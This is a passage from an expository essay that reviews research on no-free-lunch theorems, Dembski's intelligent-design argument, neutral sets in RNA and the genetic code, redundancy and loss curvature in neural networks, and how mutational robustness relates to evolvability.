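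The theorems may also not apply for two more technical reasons, though these are less helpful. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the shuffling condition fails for methods that can return to points they have already tried. Evolution does this whenever the same mutation occurs twice, but repeated tries are a waste when the scores don't change, so this hardly counts in its favour. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers. This doesn't exempt neural networks, because although their parameters can in principle take any value, a computer stores each one with a limited number of digits, which makes the search space finite.

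### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that organisms show signs of having been made by an intelligent agent. His book *No Free Lunch* (2002) applies the theorems to evolution, with genomes as the points and their fitness as the scores. Biologists call this assignment of fitness to genomes a fitness landscape, and picture fitness as height.

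Häggström sets out the argument as follows. There are about 10<sup>1,800,000,000</sup> possible DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and only a tiny fraction of them would produce a complex organism. Blind guessing would therefore never find one in the time available. According to the theorem, no other method, including mutation and selection, can be expected to do better. Dembski allows that the real landscape might be a special one that suits evolution, but says an intelligent designer must then have helped set it up.

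Häggström accepts that blind guessing is hopeless, but he objects that the real landscape is nothing like one drawn at random from all possible landscapes. In a random landscape, changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Given how often human DNA mutates, he says, "we would all be dead". The measurements in bacteria and viruses support him, since most single mutations were not lethal even in the viruses.

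Häggström uses a thought experiment to argue against giving every possible landscape equal weight, which a defender of Dembski might call the fairest approach when we don't know the real one. Suppose we measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes, with each pair far from all the others, and find that fitness is nearly the same within each pair but very different between pairs. Any scientist would conclude that neighbours tend to be alike. Someone who gives every landscape equal weight can't conclude this, because that assumption makes each genome's fitness independent of all the others. They would have to attribute the 1,000 matches to chance and expect no match in the next pair.

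This objection seems decisive to me. Equal weighting amounts to a very strong claim that what we observe is no guide to what we haven't observed, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same criticism of the learning theorem, saying that its uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

The theorems also only compare methods with one another. How long a search takes depends on how common the solutions are. If r of the K points are solutions, then averaged over all such problems, any method that never repeats itself needs

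(K + 1) / (r + 1)

tries to find one, according to Igel and Toussaint. For proteins that bind ATP, Keefe and Szostak's estimate makes this about 10<sup>11</sup> tries. Their library of random proteins was 60 times as large, so they could find some without any help from structure. The chemist Erik Tellgren made a related point about evolution, which PvM (2006), in *Intelligent Design Explained*, reported on a blog. He argued that the theorems' assumptions lead to very rugged landscapes, but that evolution would not do prohibitively badly even on those.

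Some other replies to Dembski are weaker. For example, the biologist H. Allen Orr argued that the theorems don't apply to landscapes that change over time. Häggström points out that Wolpert and Macready had proved a version for changing problems, and that this version is irrelevant to evolution for the same reason as the original.

### Where the structure comes from

Dembski's conclusion that a designer must have arranged the landscape doesn't follow. Häggström says there was never any reason to expect the laws of nature to produce a landscape drawn uniformly at random, since uniform distributions are seldom good models of physical or biological systems. He thinks similar genomes tend to have similar fitness because like causes tend to have like effects.

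That is a reasonable reply to Dembski, but it explains little. Like causes don't always have like effects, as Schützenberger's computer programs show, and his request for a principle still needs an answer specific to genomes. Häggström's one example is that most single-letter mutations in humans have no detectable effect because most human DNA doesn't code for anything. This explains why many mutations are harmless, but not why any are useful. He also accepts that similarity between neighbours does not guarantee that evolution can reach the high peaks.

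### Do real data suit neural networks?

For learning, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe the structure more specifically. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, they argue that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Simple here means having low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros are simple because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly not simple, because there are far more possible sequences of tosses than short programs. Of all bit strings of a given length, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string.

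An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over datasets with no pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues prove that when the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance, even on its training data.

The team trained networks to predict the labels in a range of real datasets, then used each network to compress its dataset's labels. The network already predicts most of the labels, so someone who has it needs only a little extra information to recover them all. Even counting the space needed to store the network, the compressed labels usually took up much less space than the original labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

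The other half of the argument is that networks tend to find simple solutions, even on data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per column. They then trained image-recognition networks on these images. Such networks are designed to use the relationships between nearby pixels in photographs. That design was no use here, but the networks still predicted well.

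The team explains this with a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where b is the length in bits of the classifier's shortest description and n is the number of training examples. For instance, a classifier that can be described in 1,000 bits and was trained on 50,000 examples will, with 99% confidence, have an error rate on new data at most about 8 percentage points higher. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can still generalise well if it has a short description. For the networks trained on tables, the bound came close to the error that the team actually measured.

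They also tested language models, and found that the probability OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the arithmetic formula needed to generate it. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The results for GPT-2, an earlier model, are stronger evidence because the team also tested it with random parameters and no training. It still produced simple sequences much more often than chance would. But "simple" in the main test meant that a short pattern repeated, and a tendency to repeat is only one kind of preference for simplicity.

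Wolpert had already criticised an earlier argument of this kind. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he says that preferring short programs is just another assumption about which problems are likely, and so is consistent with the theorems. He adds that he meant the uniform average as a tool for working out what follows from other assumptions, not as a description of the world. Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is also not enough to favour one method over another, because every method performs equally well when we average over all the ways the problems might be distributed.

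Wolpert is right that the theorems still hold. But Goldblum and colleagues don't need to refute them, because they have evidence for the assumption that real data is simple in a way that networks can exploit. They go too far when they say that the theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, the theorems show that any algorithm that learns from data alone must have such a bias.

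The match between networks and data is also incomplete. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. They therefore cannot carry out many algorithms that are short to write down and would generalise well.

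## Why do so many genomes or parameter settings give the same result?

Häggström didn't really explain why similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Much of the reason is redundancy, meaning that many different configurations have the same outcome. This is usually because the outcome depends on only part of the configuration, so changes to the rest do no harm.

A neutral set is all the configurations that share an outcome. (Biologists often call it a "neutral network", which is too easy to confuse with "neural network".) Whether single changes are harmless depends as much on how the set's members are arranged as on how many there are, because even a large set could be scattered so widely that no two members are a single change apart.

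### The genetic code

In the genetic code, each of the 61 triplets that specify an amino acid has nine possible single-letter changes. Of these 549 changes, 134 (24%) leave the amino acid the same. The amino acid stays the same in 69% of third-letter changes, 4% of first-letter changes and none of the second-letter changes.

Redundancy alone would not give such a high figure. If the triplets were reassigned at random, with each amino acid keeping the same number of them, on average only about 4.5% of the changes would leave the amino acid the same. The share is five times higher in the real code because most triplets for the same amino acid differ by only one letter.

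Serine is an exception. Four of its triplets start with TC, and the other two are AGT and AGC. Getting from TCT to AGT takes two changes, and the triplet in between specifies either threonine or cysteine. Serine's neutral set is therefore split into two groups that no single mutation connects.

### RNA shapes

Biologists have studied neutral sets most thoroughly in RNA. A strand of RNA folds back on itself, and its letters pair up, G with C and A with U (G can also pair weakly with U). The paired stretches are called stems and the unpaired ones loops. A computer can predict from the sequence which letters will pair, and for short strands it can do this for every possible sequence. An RNA's shape here means this predicted pattern of pairs.

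Most of the 16.8 million RNA sequences of 12 letters don't fold at all, and the rest fold into only 57 shapes. The 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> sequences of 20 letters form 11,218 shapes. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* (Greenbury and Ahnert, 2015) reports that 95% of 20-letter sequences belong to just 10% of the shapes.

Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, had already found that a few RNA shapes are common and many are rare. They also found that sequences with the same shape are scattered all over the search space, yet form extensive networks in which single mutations lead from one sequence to the next, much as a road system connects distant towns.

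Natural RNAs can have enormous neutral sets. *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* estimates the sizes for 82 of them, each 30 to 50 letters long. More than 10<sup>22</sup> sequences share the predicted shape of one RNA from the microbe *Pyrococcus abyssi*. But there are about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of 50 letters, so this is still only about one in 100 million. (The paper says one in a billion, which doesn't match its own figures.)

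### Free and constrained sites

A simple model shows how an outcome can be this rare and still survive most mutations. Suppose a molecule has 20 sites, each with one of four letters, and its shape depends on only 8 of them. Any change to those 8 alters the shape, and no change to the other 12 does. The neutral set then contains every sequence with the right letters at those 8 sites, which is one sequence in 4<sup>8</sup>, or 1 in 65,536. But 12 of the 20 sites are free to change, so 60% of single changes preserve the shape.

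The neutral set is also connected. Changing the free sites one at a time can turn any member into any other, and two members can differ at up to 12 of the 20 sites.

If the same number of sequences were assigned to the shape at random, neighbours would be no more alike than any other two sequences, and the shape's robustness would equal its frequency, here about 0.0015%. *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of random assignment as its baseline. Each sequence has 60 neighbours. With free sites, 36 of them share its shape, whereas under random assignment fewer than one sequence in 1,000 would have even one such neighbour. Maynard Smith's condition, that a working sequence should have more than one working neighbour on average, is therefore met with free sites but not under random assignment.

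The general result takes only a few lines. Let there be L sites, k possible letters at each, and c constrained sites. The frequency f and the robustness ρ are

f = k<sup>−c</sup>

ρ = 1 − c/L.

Since c = −log<sub>k</sub> f, it follows that

ρ = 1 + (log<sub>k</sub> f) / L.

Robustness therefore rises with the logarithm of frequency. In the example, freeing one more site makes the shape four times as common but adds only one-twentieth to its robustness. A shape can likewise become thousands of times rarer and lose only part of its robustness.

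| Constrained sites, out of 20 | Frequency of the outcome | Robustness | Robustness under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 60% | 0.0015% |
| 12 | 1 in 17 million | 40% | 0.000006% |
| 16 | 1 in 4 billion | 20% | 0.00000002% |

The constrained sites can differ between outcomes. Greenbury and Ahnert studied strings of 0s and 1s in which the digits up to and including the first "11" determine the outcome and the rest have no effect. A 16-digit string that starts 0011 has 4 constrained sites, so one-sixteenth of all strings give the same outcome, and 75% of single-digit changes preserve it. This rule also produces a few common outcomes and many rare ones, because each additional constrained site halves an outcome's frequency, while the number of outcomes with that many constrained sites grows by a factor of about 1.6.

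### Does the formula fit?

In *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* (2023), Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues proved that no arrangement of a neutral set can be more robust than the formula allows. The most robust arrangements use all the possibilities at one site before varying the next. In 12- and 15-letter RNAs and a simplified model of protein folding, the team found that many connected pieces of neutral sets had exactly this maximum robustness, and that small pieces reached it more often than large ones.

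Whole neutral sets do less well because they are often split into several pieces. In RNA the reason is much the same as for serine. Single mutations can't turn a C–G pair in a stem into a G–C pair without breaking the pair on the way. Each pair can face either way, so a stem of n pairs splits the neutral set into about 2<sup>n</sup> pieces, according to Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) counted 645 connected pieces for the 57 shapes of 12-letter RNA. That is about 11 per shape, roughly what stems of three or four pairs would give.

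Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues compared three systems with the lottery: RNA, the simplified proteins, and square tiles that stick together into clusters. In all three, robustness was far higher than in the lottery, by several orders of magnitude for the rarer outcomes. Even sequences several mutations apart were more likely than chance to share an outcome. The logarithmic relation is only rough, though, and *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (2013) calls it "very approximate" for the tiles.

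A good fit also wouldn't prove that free sites are the cause. The formula gives an upper limit for any neutral set, so a set that is tightly packed for another reason would also come close to it. Where the harmless mutations fall is better evidence. Greenbury and Ahnert cite several studies of RNA in which changes in loops were much more likely to preserve the shape than changes in stems.

This is only part of the principle Schützenberger asked for at the Wistar meeting, because it explains harmless mutations but not useful ones. When an outcome does not depend on some of the sites, configurations with that outcome will be neighbours, and evolution does not first have to arrange them that way. The same pattern appears in systems that have never evolved. Sappington and Mohanty (2023), in *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding*, found that common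 outcomes are much more robust than expected by chance in a model of disordered magnets and in small quantum circuits, some of which they ran on an IBM quantum computer.

### Symmetries and idle units in networks

Neural networks have exact redundancy too. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results, and sends a signal to the next layer. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function that the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10<sup>2567</sup> possible orders. But most of the reordered copies are far apart in parameter space, so they don't explain why a small change does no harm.

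Another symmetry does apply to small changes. A common kind of unit outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If we double the weights coming into such a unit and halve the weights going out, the network's function stays the same. Any other positive factor also works, so a continuous curve of equivalent settings runs through every setting of the parameters. But this gives only one direction per unit in which the weights can change without changing the function. A million weights connect two layers of 1,000 units each, so there is only about one such direction for every 1,000 weights.

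Many parameter settings also give the same result because some units are idle. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Genes can go unused in a similar way. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws by following nine genes. The ninth gene sets the number of stages of growth. If growth stops early, some of the other genes are never used, so mutations in them don't change the figure.

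Real models seem to have spare capacity. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) cites several studies in which researchers removed many of the weights of BERT, an early language model, with little loss of performance.

*Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, a forum post, gives another possible reason why some functions have more parameter settings than others. It argues that a layered network favours functions that can be split into a chain of steps in many ways, because each way adds more settings. The argument is plausible, but it relies only on counting, and the post reports no experiments.

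### Curvature and random noise

Exact redundancy doesn't account for most of a network's tolerance. Most random changes do alter the function a little, and what matters is how much they raise the loss. For a small change ε to the parameters θ,

loss(θ + ε) ≈ loss(θ) + g<sup>T</sup>ε + ½ ε<sup>T</sup>Hε,

where g is the slope of the loss and H is the curvature matrix, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Now draw each number in ε independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The slope term averages out to zero, because the noise is as likely to go uphill as downhill. In the curvature term, the product of two different numbers also averages zero, while the square of each number averages σ². That leaves

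expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² Tr(H),

where Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. (Springer and colleagues' formula for the damage from a random move has the same form, with the sensitivity of the model's outputs in place of the curvature of its loss.)

Suppose a network with a billion parameters is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. The loss curves in 100 directions, with a curvature of 1 in each, and is flat in the rest. A step of length 1 along one of the curved directions raises the loss by 0.5. A random step of the same length is spread over all billion directions, so on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length falls in the curved ones. It therefore raises the loss by an average of only 0.00000005, one ten-millionth as much as the step along a curved direction.

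This could explain why the language models that Chen and colleagues tested kept working after long random moves but collapsed after a short move in the most damaging direction. It could also explain why so many random directions had similar effects. In the invented network, the rise in loss depends on the sum of 100 squared random numbers, and such sums vary by only about 14% around their average.

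The formula also shows that extra parameters need not make a network more fragile. Adding a billion flat directions while keeping the noise on each parameter the same doesn't change the expected rise in loss. This doesn't establish that extra flat directions give bigger language models wider basins, since their total curvature could also be different.

The formula holds only for small changes, so we can't use it to predict where a basin ends. Curvature also depends on which weights produce the function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is to multiply by 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Whenever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the curvatures add up to a² + b². This sum is 2 if both weights are 1, but about 100 if a is 10 and b is 0.1, so the second setting is about 50 times as sensitive to noise even though the function is the same. Triplets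 in the same neutral set can differ in a similar way. CTG and TTA both specify leucine, but four of the nine changes to CTG preserve it, compared with two of nine for TTA.

### How many directions matter?

Researchers can't calculate the full curvature matrix of a large model, but they can estimate how tightly a task constrains its parameters in other ways, such as by measuring the task's intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues introduced this measure in 2018. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to language models by taking a pre-trained model, picking d random directions in its parameter space, and fine-tuning it only along those directions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives at least 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

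RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of parameters but needed only 207 to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Some of the 207 set how much each layer should change, and without these the model needed 322. On a much larger set of paired questions, it needed 774.

In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly miss another line, but a random plane will usually cross it. Similarly, a random d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space can be expected to meet a set of solutions only if the set has at least about D − d dimensions. So if about 200 random directions are enough to find a good solution, the set of good solutions probably has only about 200 fewer dimensions than the whole space. The intrinsic dimension is then roughly the number of constraints, like the 8 constrained sites out of 20.

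However, the target was rather easy. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answers yes is right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment also used training to find a good point within the slice, so it doesn't show that a random point in the slice would be any good.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that the intrinsic dimension fell during pre-training and tended to be lower in larger models. The finding about model size is less certain because the models they compared also differed in how they were trained. The idea that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension helped inspire LoRA, now a common fine-tuning method.

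Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures redundancy by volume instead. Take all the parameter settings near a trained network whose loss is at most t above the network's own, and let V be their volume. As t gets smaller, V shrinks roughly as

V ∝ t<sup>λ</sup>,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that much of the volume remains even when the tolerance is strict. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in c directions and is flat in the others, the region's width in each of the c directions is proportional to √t, and λ is c/2. Each constrained direction cuts the volume by a factor of √t, just as each constrained site makes a sequence's outcome k times rarer.

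The local learning coefficient also handles cases where curvature is misleading. For example, if a unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the network's output should be zero, the loss is (ab)². When both weights are zero, either can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. The curvature matrix doesn't show this constraint, because all its entries are zero there. The coefficient is ½, the same as for one ordinary constrained direction.

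For large networks, researchers have to estimate λ. They move the parameters randomly near the trained values and measure the average rise in loss. The estimate can depend on how they set up the sampling.

### Paths between solutions

If good settings fill so many dimensions, separately trained networks may be connected, like RNA sequences with the same shape. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks from different random starting points. The loss rose steeply along the straight line between two of these networks, but the team found a path with a single bend along which the loss stayed low.

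Later work suggests that much of the barrier on the straight line comes from the order of the units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. This nearly removed the barrier for some very wide networks, but a barrier remained for narrower ones.

Random changes wouldn't necessarily follow these paths from one network to the other. Garipov's team had to train the position of the bend. Similarly, in Smerlak's simulations of the word game, a path from OPUS to ARTS existed, but populations seldom followed it.

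### Where the comparison breaks down

Two genetic sequences can have exactly the same outcome, but exact equality is too strict a standard for networks, whose parameters are continuous. If changing the parameters in even one direction changes the function, the settings that compute exactly the same function have zero volume, like a sheet with no thickness. Random noise will then almost always change the function slightly. A neutral set of networks must therefore include functions that differ within some tolerance, and the size of the set depends on the tolerance we choose.

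Approximate equality, unlike exact equality, also doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. If sequence A has the same shape as B, and B has the same shape as C, then A has the same shape as C. But network A may be within the tolerance of B, and B within the tolerance of C, while A and C differ by more than the tolerance. A long series of changes, each within the tolerance of the previous network, can therefore add up to a large change in the network's behavior.

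Biology is less exact than the RNA calculations make it look, though. A real RNA molecule flickers between several shapes, and Sappington and Mohanty worked out what this does to robustness. Suppose that a share s of all sequences can take on a shape, and that each of them has it for a fraction p of the time. Then, if those sequences are packed as tightly as possible, the formula becomes

ρ ≈ p × (1 + (log<sub>k</sub> s) / L).

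If 8 of 20 sites are constrained, robustness is 60% when each molecule always has the shape, but 30% when it has the shape half the time. In the team's calculations, raising the temperature lowered robustness, and the rarest shapes were hardly more robust than they would be under the lottery.

Shapes that are only similar can also count as the same result. Mohanty and colleagues grouped RNA shapes that differed only in details such as the length of a stem. They had expected the merged shapes to stay close to the maximum robustness for their frequency, but the rarer ones fell further below it. Mutations between the original shapes within a group were probably too uncommon to make up the difference.

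Mutations and noise are also harmless for different reasons. A single mutation affects one site and is harmless if that site is unconstrained. Noise changes every parameter at once, including the ones that matter, and is harmless only because so little of it falls in the sensitive directions. With 8 constrained sites out of 20, 40% of single mutants lose the shape completely and the rest keep it. In the invented network with a billion parameters, practically every noisy copy performs very slightly worse than the original.

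## How can a system that resists change still produce novelty?

Robustness looks like an obstacle to evolution. If 60 of a sequence's 100 possible mutations leave its outcome unchanged, only 40 can produce anything new, and selection has less variation to act on. By this reasoning, more robust organisms should adapt more slowly.

A mutation that leaves a protein unchanged can still make new changes possible. In the genetic code, CTG specifies leucine and TGG specifies tryptophan. They differ in two letters, so no single-letter mutation can turn one into the other. But CTG can mutate to TTG, which also specifies leucine, and a second mutation can then turn TTG into TGG.

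### One sequence and a whole neutral set

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Andreas Wagner (2008) argued that the two properties seem to conflict because each term is used for two different things. He defined each property separately for a single RNA sequence and for an RNA shape.

| | Robustness | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Of a sequence | Share of its neighbours that have the same shape | Number of other shapes among its neighbours |
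| Of a shape | Average robustness of all the sequences with that shape | Number of other shapes among the neighbours of all those sequences |

Greenbury and Ahnert's strings of 0s and 1s, in which nothing after the first "11" matters, show how the two levels can disagree. Here are two outcomes of 16-digit strings, leaving out mutants that contain no "11" at all:

| Outcome | Robustness | Other outcomes one mutation away from a single string | Other outcomes one mutation away from the whole neutral set |
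|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 75% | At most 4 | 378 |
| 00000011 | 50% | At most 8 | 60 |

Mutating any one string with the more robust outcome gives fewer alternatives, but mutating all the strings with that outcome (its neutral set) gives many more. If the start of a string changes from 0011 to 0010, the first "11" must come later, and digits that previously had no effect determine where. The same mutation therefore has different results in different members of the neutral set, and the more robust outcome has far more members.

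Wagner found the same reversal in RNA. He used sequences of 30 letters, which have 90 neighbours each, and predicted their shapes by computer. Across 75,000 sequences, each with a different shape, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1. He then compared the 25,000 most common shapes in his sample, using 100 sequences for each, and found a correlation of +0.55.

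Two facts explain the change of sign. First, the most common shapes in his sample were 1,600 times as frequent as the rarest, while the robustness of sequences varied only 37-fold, so a robust shape has slightly less variety around each sequence but far more sequences. Second, those sequences tend to have different shapes around them. If all 100 sequences with a given shape had the same shapes around them, the number of distinct shapes near the whole group would be 1% of the sum of the separate counts, but it was typically 60%.

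Part of the +0.55 correlation comes from how Wagner estimated evolvability, though. He couldn't list every sequence with a given shape, so he multiplied the number of shapes he found near his 100 sequences by the given shape's frequency, which was itself correlated with robustness, at 0.64.

His simulations of evolving populations don't have this problem. He started 20 populations on a common shape and 20 on one about 1,000 times rarer. Each population began as 500 identical sequences. In each generation, every sequence mutated once, and copies of surviving mutants replaced any that had lost the shape. After 10 generations, an average of 2,118 other shapes were one mutation away from the populations with the common shape, compared with 874 for the rare one. Mutations had eliminated fewer members of the robust populations, so they had become more diverse.

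The effect was weaker across a wider range of shapes. In 4,000 populations, each with a different shape, the correlation between the shape's frequency and the number of shapes within reach was only 0.27. The effect also took longer to appear in small populations with few mutations, whose members are nearly always identical. Such a population can't spread out, but it drifts faster through the neutral set if its shape is robust, and encounters more new shapes over time.

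### Does the pattern hold generally?

In Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures drawn from nine genes, it is also true that the more robust an outcome is as a whole, the more other outcomes mutations can reach from it, according to *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* tested this relation in models where one sequence can have several outcomes. The relation was clear in RNA, less clear in clusters of self-assembling tiles, and absent from a simplified model of proteins. In the protein model, mutations could already lead from every outcome to nearly every other, so extra robustness could add almost no new ones.

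Mayer and Hansen (2017) raised a more serious objection in *Evolvability and robustness*. They generated large numbers of random genotype–phenotype maps and found that the more robust outcomes within a map tended to be more evolvable, but that maps with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability. They treat each map as representing one characteristic of an organism. A more robust state of a characteristic may therefore also be more evolvable than its other states, but a characteristic that is robust in all its states tends to be less evolvable than other characteristics.

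This does not contradict Wagner's results for RNA, where he compared shapes within a single map, but it means those results can't support the general claim that robust systems are more evolvable.

### When robustness speeds up adaptation

Having more shapes within reach also doesn't make a particular one quicker to find. Wagner picked pairs of shapes at random and mutated a sequence with the first shape until it had the second, rejecting any mutation that took it further from the target. The number of steps was almost unrelated to the starting sequence's robustness. A typical search passed through 63 different shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering. The target's frequency mattered more, and rare shapes took longer to find.

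In 2010, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness helps a population find a specific improvement. (Their co-author Günter Wagner is not the Wagner of the RNA study.) Their model has three main quantities:

- q is the share of mutations that are neutral, and so measures robustness.
- K is the number of other outcomes that mutations can produce from one genotype.
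- P is the total number of other outcomes.

At first, all P alternative outcomes are lethal, so only neutral mutants survive. Each neutral mutation gives its carrier a new random set of K outcomes within reach. Then the environment changes and one of the P outcomes becomes the best. Draghi and colleagues calculated the average time until the first individual with that outcome appears.

An individual is adaptable if the new best outcome is one of the K within its reach. For a genotype that is not yet adaptable, the shortest route takes two mutations:

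chance that the first is neutral and makes the genotype adaptable = q × K/P

chance that the second then produces the best outcome = (1 − q) × 1/K

Multiplying these gives q(1 − q)/P. This is zero if q is 0, because no neutral mutants survive to become adaptable, and zero if q is 1, because no mutation has any effect. It is highest when q is one-half.

The best value of q is not always one-half in the full model, because that model also includes individuals that were adaptable before the environment changed and lineages that pass through several neutral mutations. The best q rises as K/P falls. If K is 5 and P is 100, only one genotype in 20 is adaptable, and a population with little robustness may contain none. A somewhat more robust population holds more neutral variants, each with a 1-in-20 chance of being adaptable.

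If K equals P, every genotype is adaptable from the start. Neutral mutations then bring nothing new within reach, and robustness only reduces the supply of non-neutral mutations. More robust populations therefore always adapt more slowly, as in the simple argument. Larger populations and higher mutation rates also bring the model's results closer to the simple argument, presumably because such populations are likely to contain adaptable individuals already.

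RNA is well inside the range where robustness can help. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a 40-letter sequence can reach about 19 other shapes, out of more than 60,000. A neutral mutation replaces only about 30% of those 19, whereas the basic model assumes it replaces all of them. Even so, adaptation in simulated RNA populations was again fastest at intermediate robustness. The result also held when they made the alternative outcomes harmful instead of lethal, and when they let robustness vary between genotypes.

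### Laboratory tests

Real molecules have neutral paths with different possibilities at different points along them, as these models require. Schultes and Bartel worked with two ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that act as enzymes. One comes from the human hepatitis delta virus and cuts itself. The other is synthetic and joins pieces of RNA. Their sequences and shapes are unrelated, but the researchers changed one into the other through about 40 mutations, and the enzyme's activity hardly changed for most of the way. Around the halfway point, four mutations were enough to switch from one activity to the other. The researchers chose the mutations, so the experiment shows that a path exists but not that random mutation would follow it.

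Experiments on paraoxonase, an enzyme found in blood, come closer to testing hidden variation, which means genetic differences that have no visible effect until the environment or other genes change. Researchers made about 300 variants that did the enzyme's main job about as well as the original. Some needed fewer further mutations than the original did to become good at a different job. In related experiments, mutations that hardly affected the main job made the enzyme's weak side activities ten to a million times stronger.

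Robustness can also help without a slow spread through a neutral set, because extra stability can let a protein stay folded after a mutation that gives it a new function. Bloom and colleagues introduced random mutations into more and less stable versions of an enzyme called cytochrome P450. The more stable versions more readily evolved the ability to act on new substances. The folding formula offers a likely reason. Suppose a useful mutation adds 3 to the folding energy. A protein that starts at −5 ends at −2 and is still 97% folded, whereas one that starts at −3 ends at 0 and is only half folded.

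Evidence also comes from whole viruses. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008) found that more robust laboratory populations evolved heat tolerance more readily.

None of these experiments establishes that intermediate robustness is best. Draghi and colleagues point out that comparing a high-robustness strain with a low-robustness one can't reveal a curve that rises and then falls. An experiment would have to cover many levels of robustness to do that.

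### Do populations get stuck on local peaks?

Producing new variants is not enough if none of them is an improvement. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932, worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. A genotype is on a low peak if any one mutation would make it less fit, even though much fitter genotypes exist elsewhere.

A population can climb to a high peak without crossing a valley only if an accessible path leads there from its starting point, meaning a series of single mutations in which no step lowers fitness. This is stricter than Maynard Smith's word game, where each step only had to produce a real word. Some researchers require every step to raise fitness, while others also allow neutral steps. Srivastava and colleagues describe an early experiment on an *E. coli* enzyme that protects the bacterium from an antibiotic. Five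 mutations together made the enzyme far more effective. They can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a far larger landscape. They edited nine letters of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They then measured how well the bacteria did in the presence of the drug for nearly all 262,144 possible combinations of those letters.

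The landscape had 514 peaks, yet Papkou and colleagues found abundant uphill paths to the highest ones. Each genotype has 27 neighbours, so if fitness were completely random, a genotype would have a 1 in 28 chance of being fitter than all of them and therefore a peak. A random landscape of this size would have about 9,400 peaks, 18 times as many as the real one.

Even on random landscapes, populations are less likely to get trapped than Wright's picture suggests. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for long sequences of four letters with random fitness, accessible paths lead to an average peak from about 53% of all genotypes. The space has so many directions that there is often a way around a valley. But paths to many different peaks can start from the same genotype, so a population may still end up on a low one.

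Neutral sets provide more paths to fitter outcomes. In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) used computer models of RNA shapes, folded proteins and protein complexes. They gave each outcome a random fitness and searched for paths to the fittest one, using only steps that raised fitness or left it unchanged. Such paths existed from almost every other outcome. All the genotypes with the same outcome have the same fitness, and many of them are neighbours, so this landscape differs from the random one in the no-free-lunch theorems.

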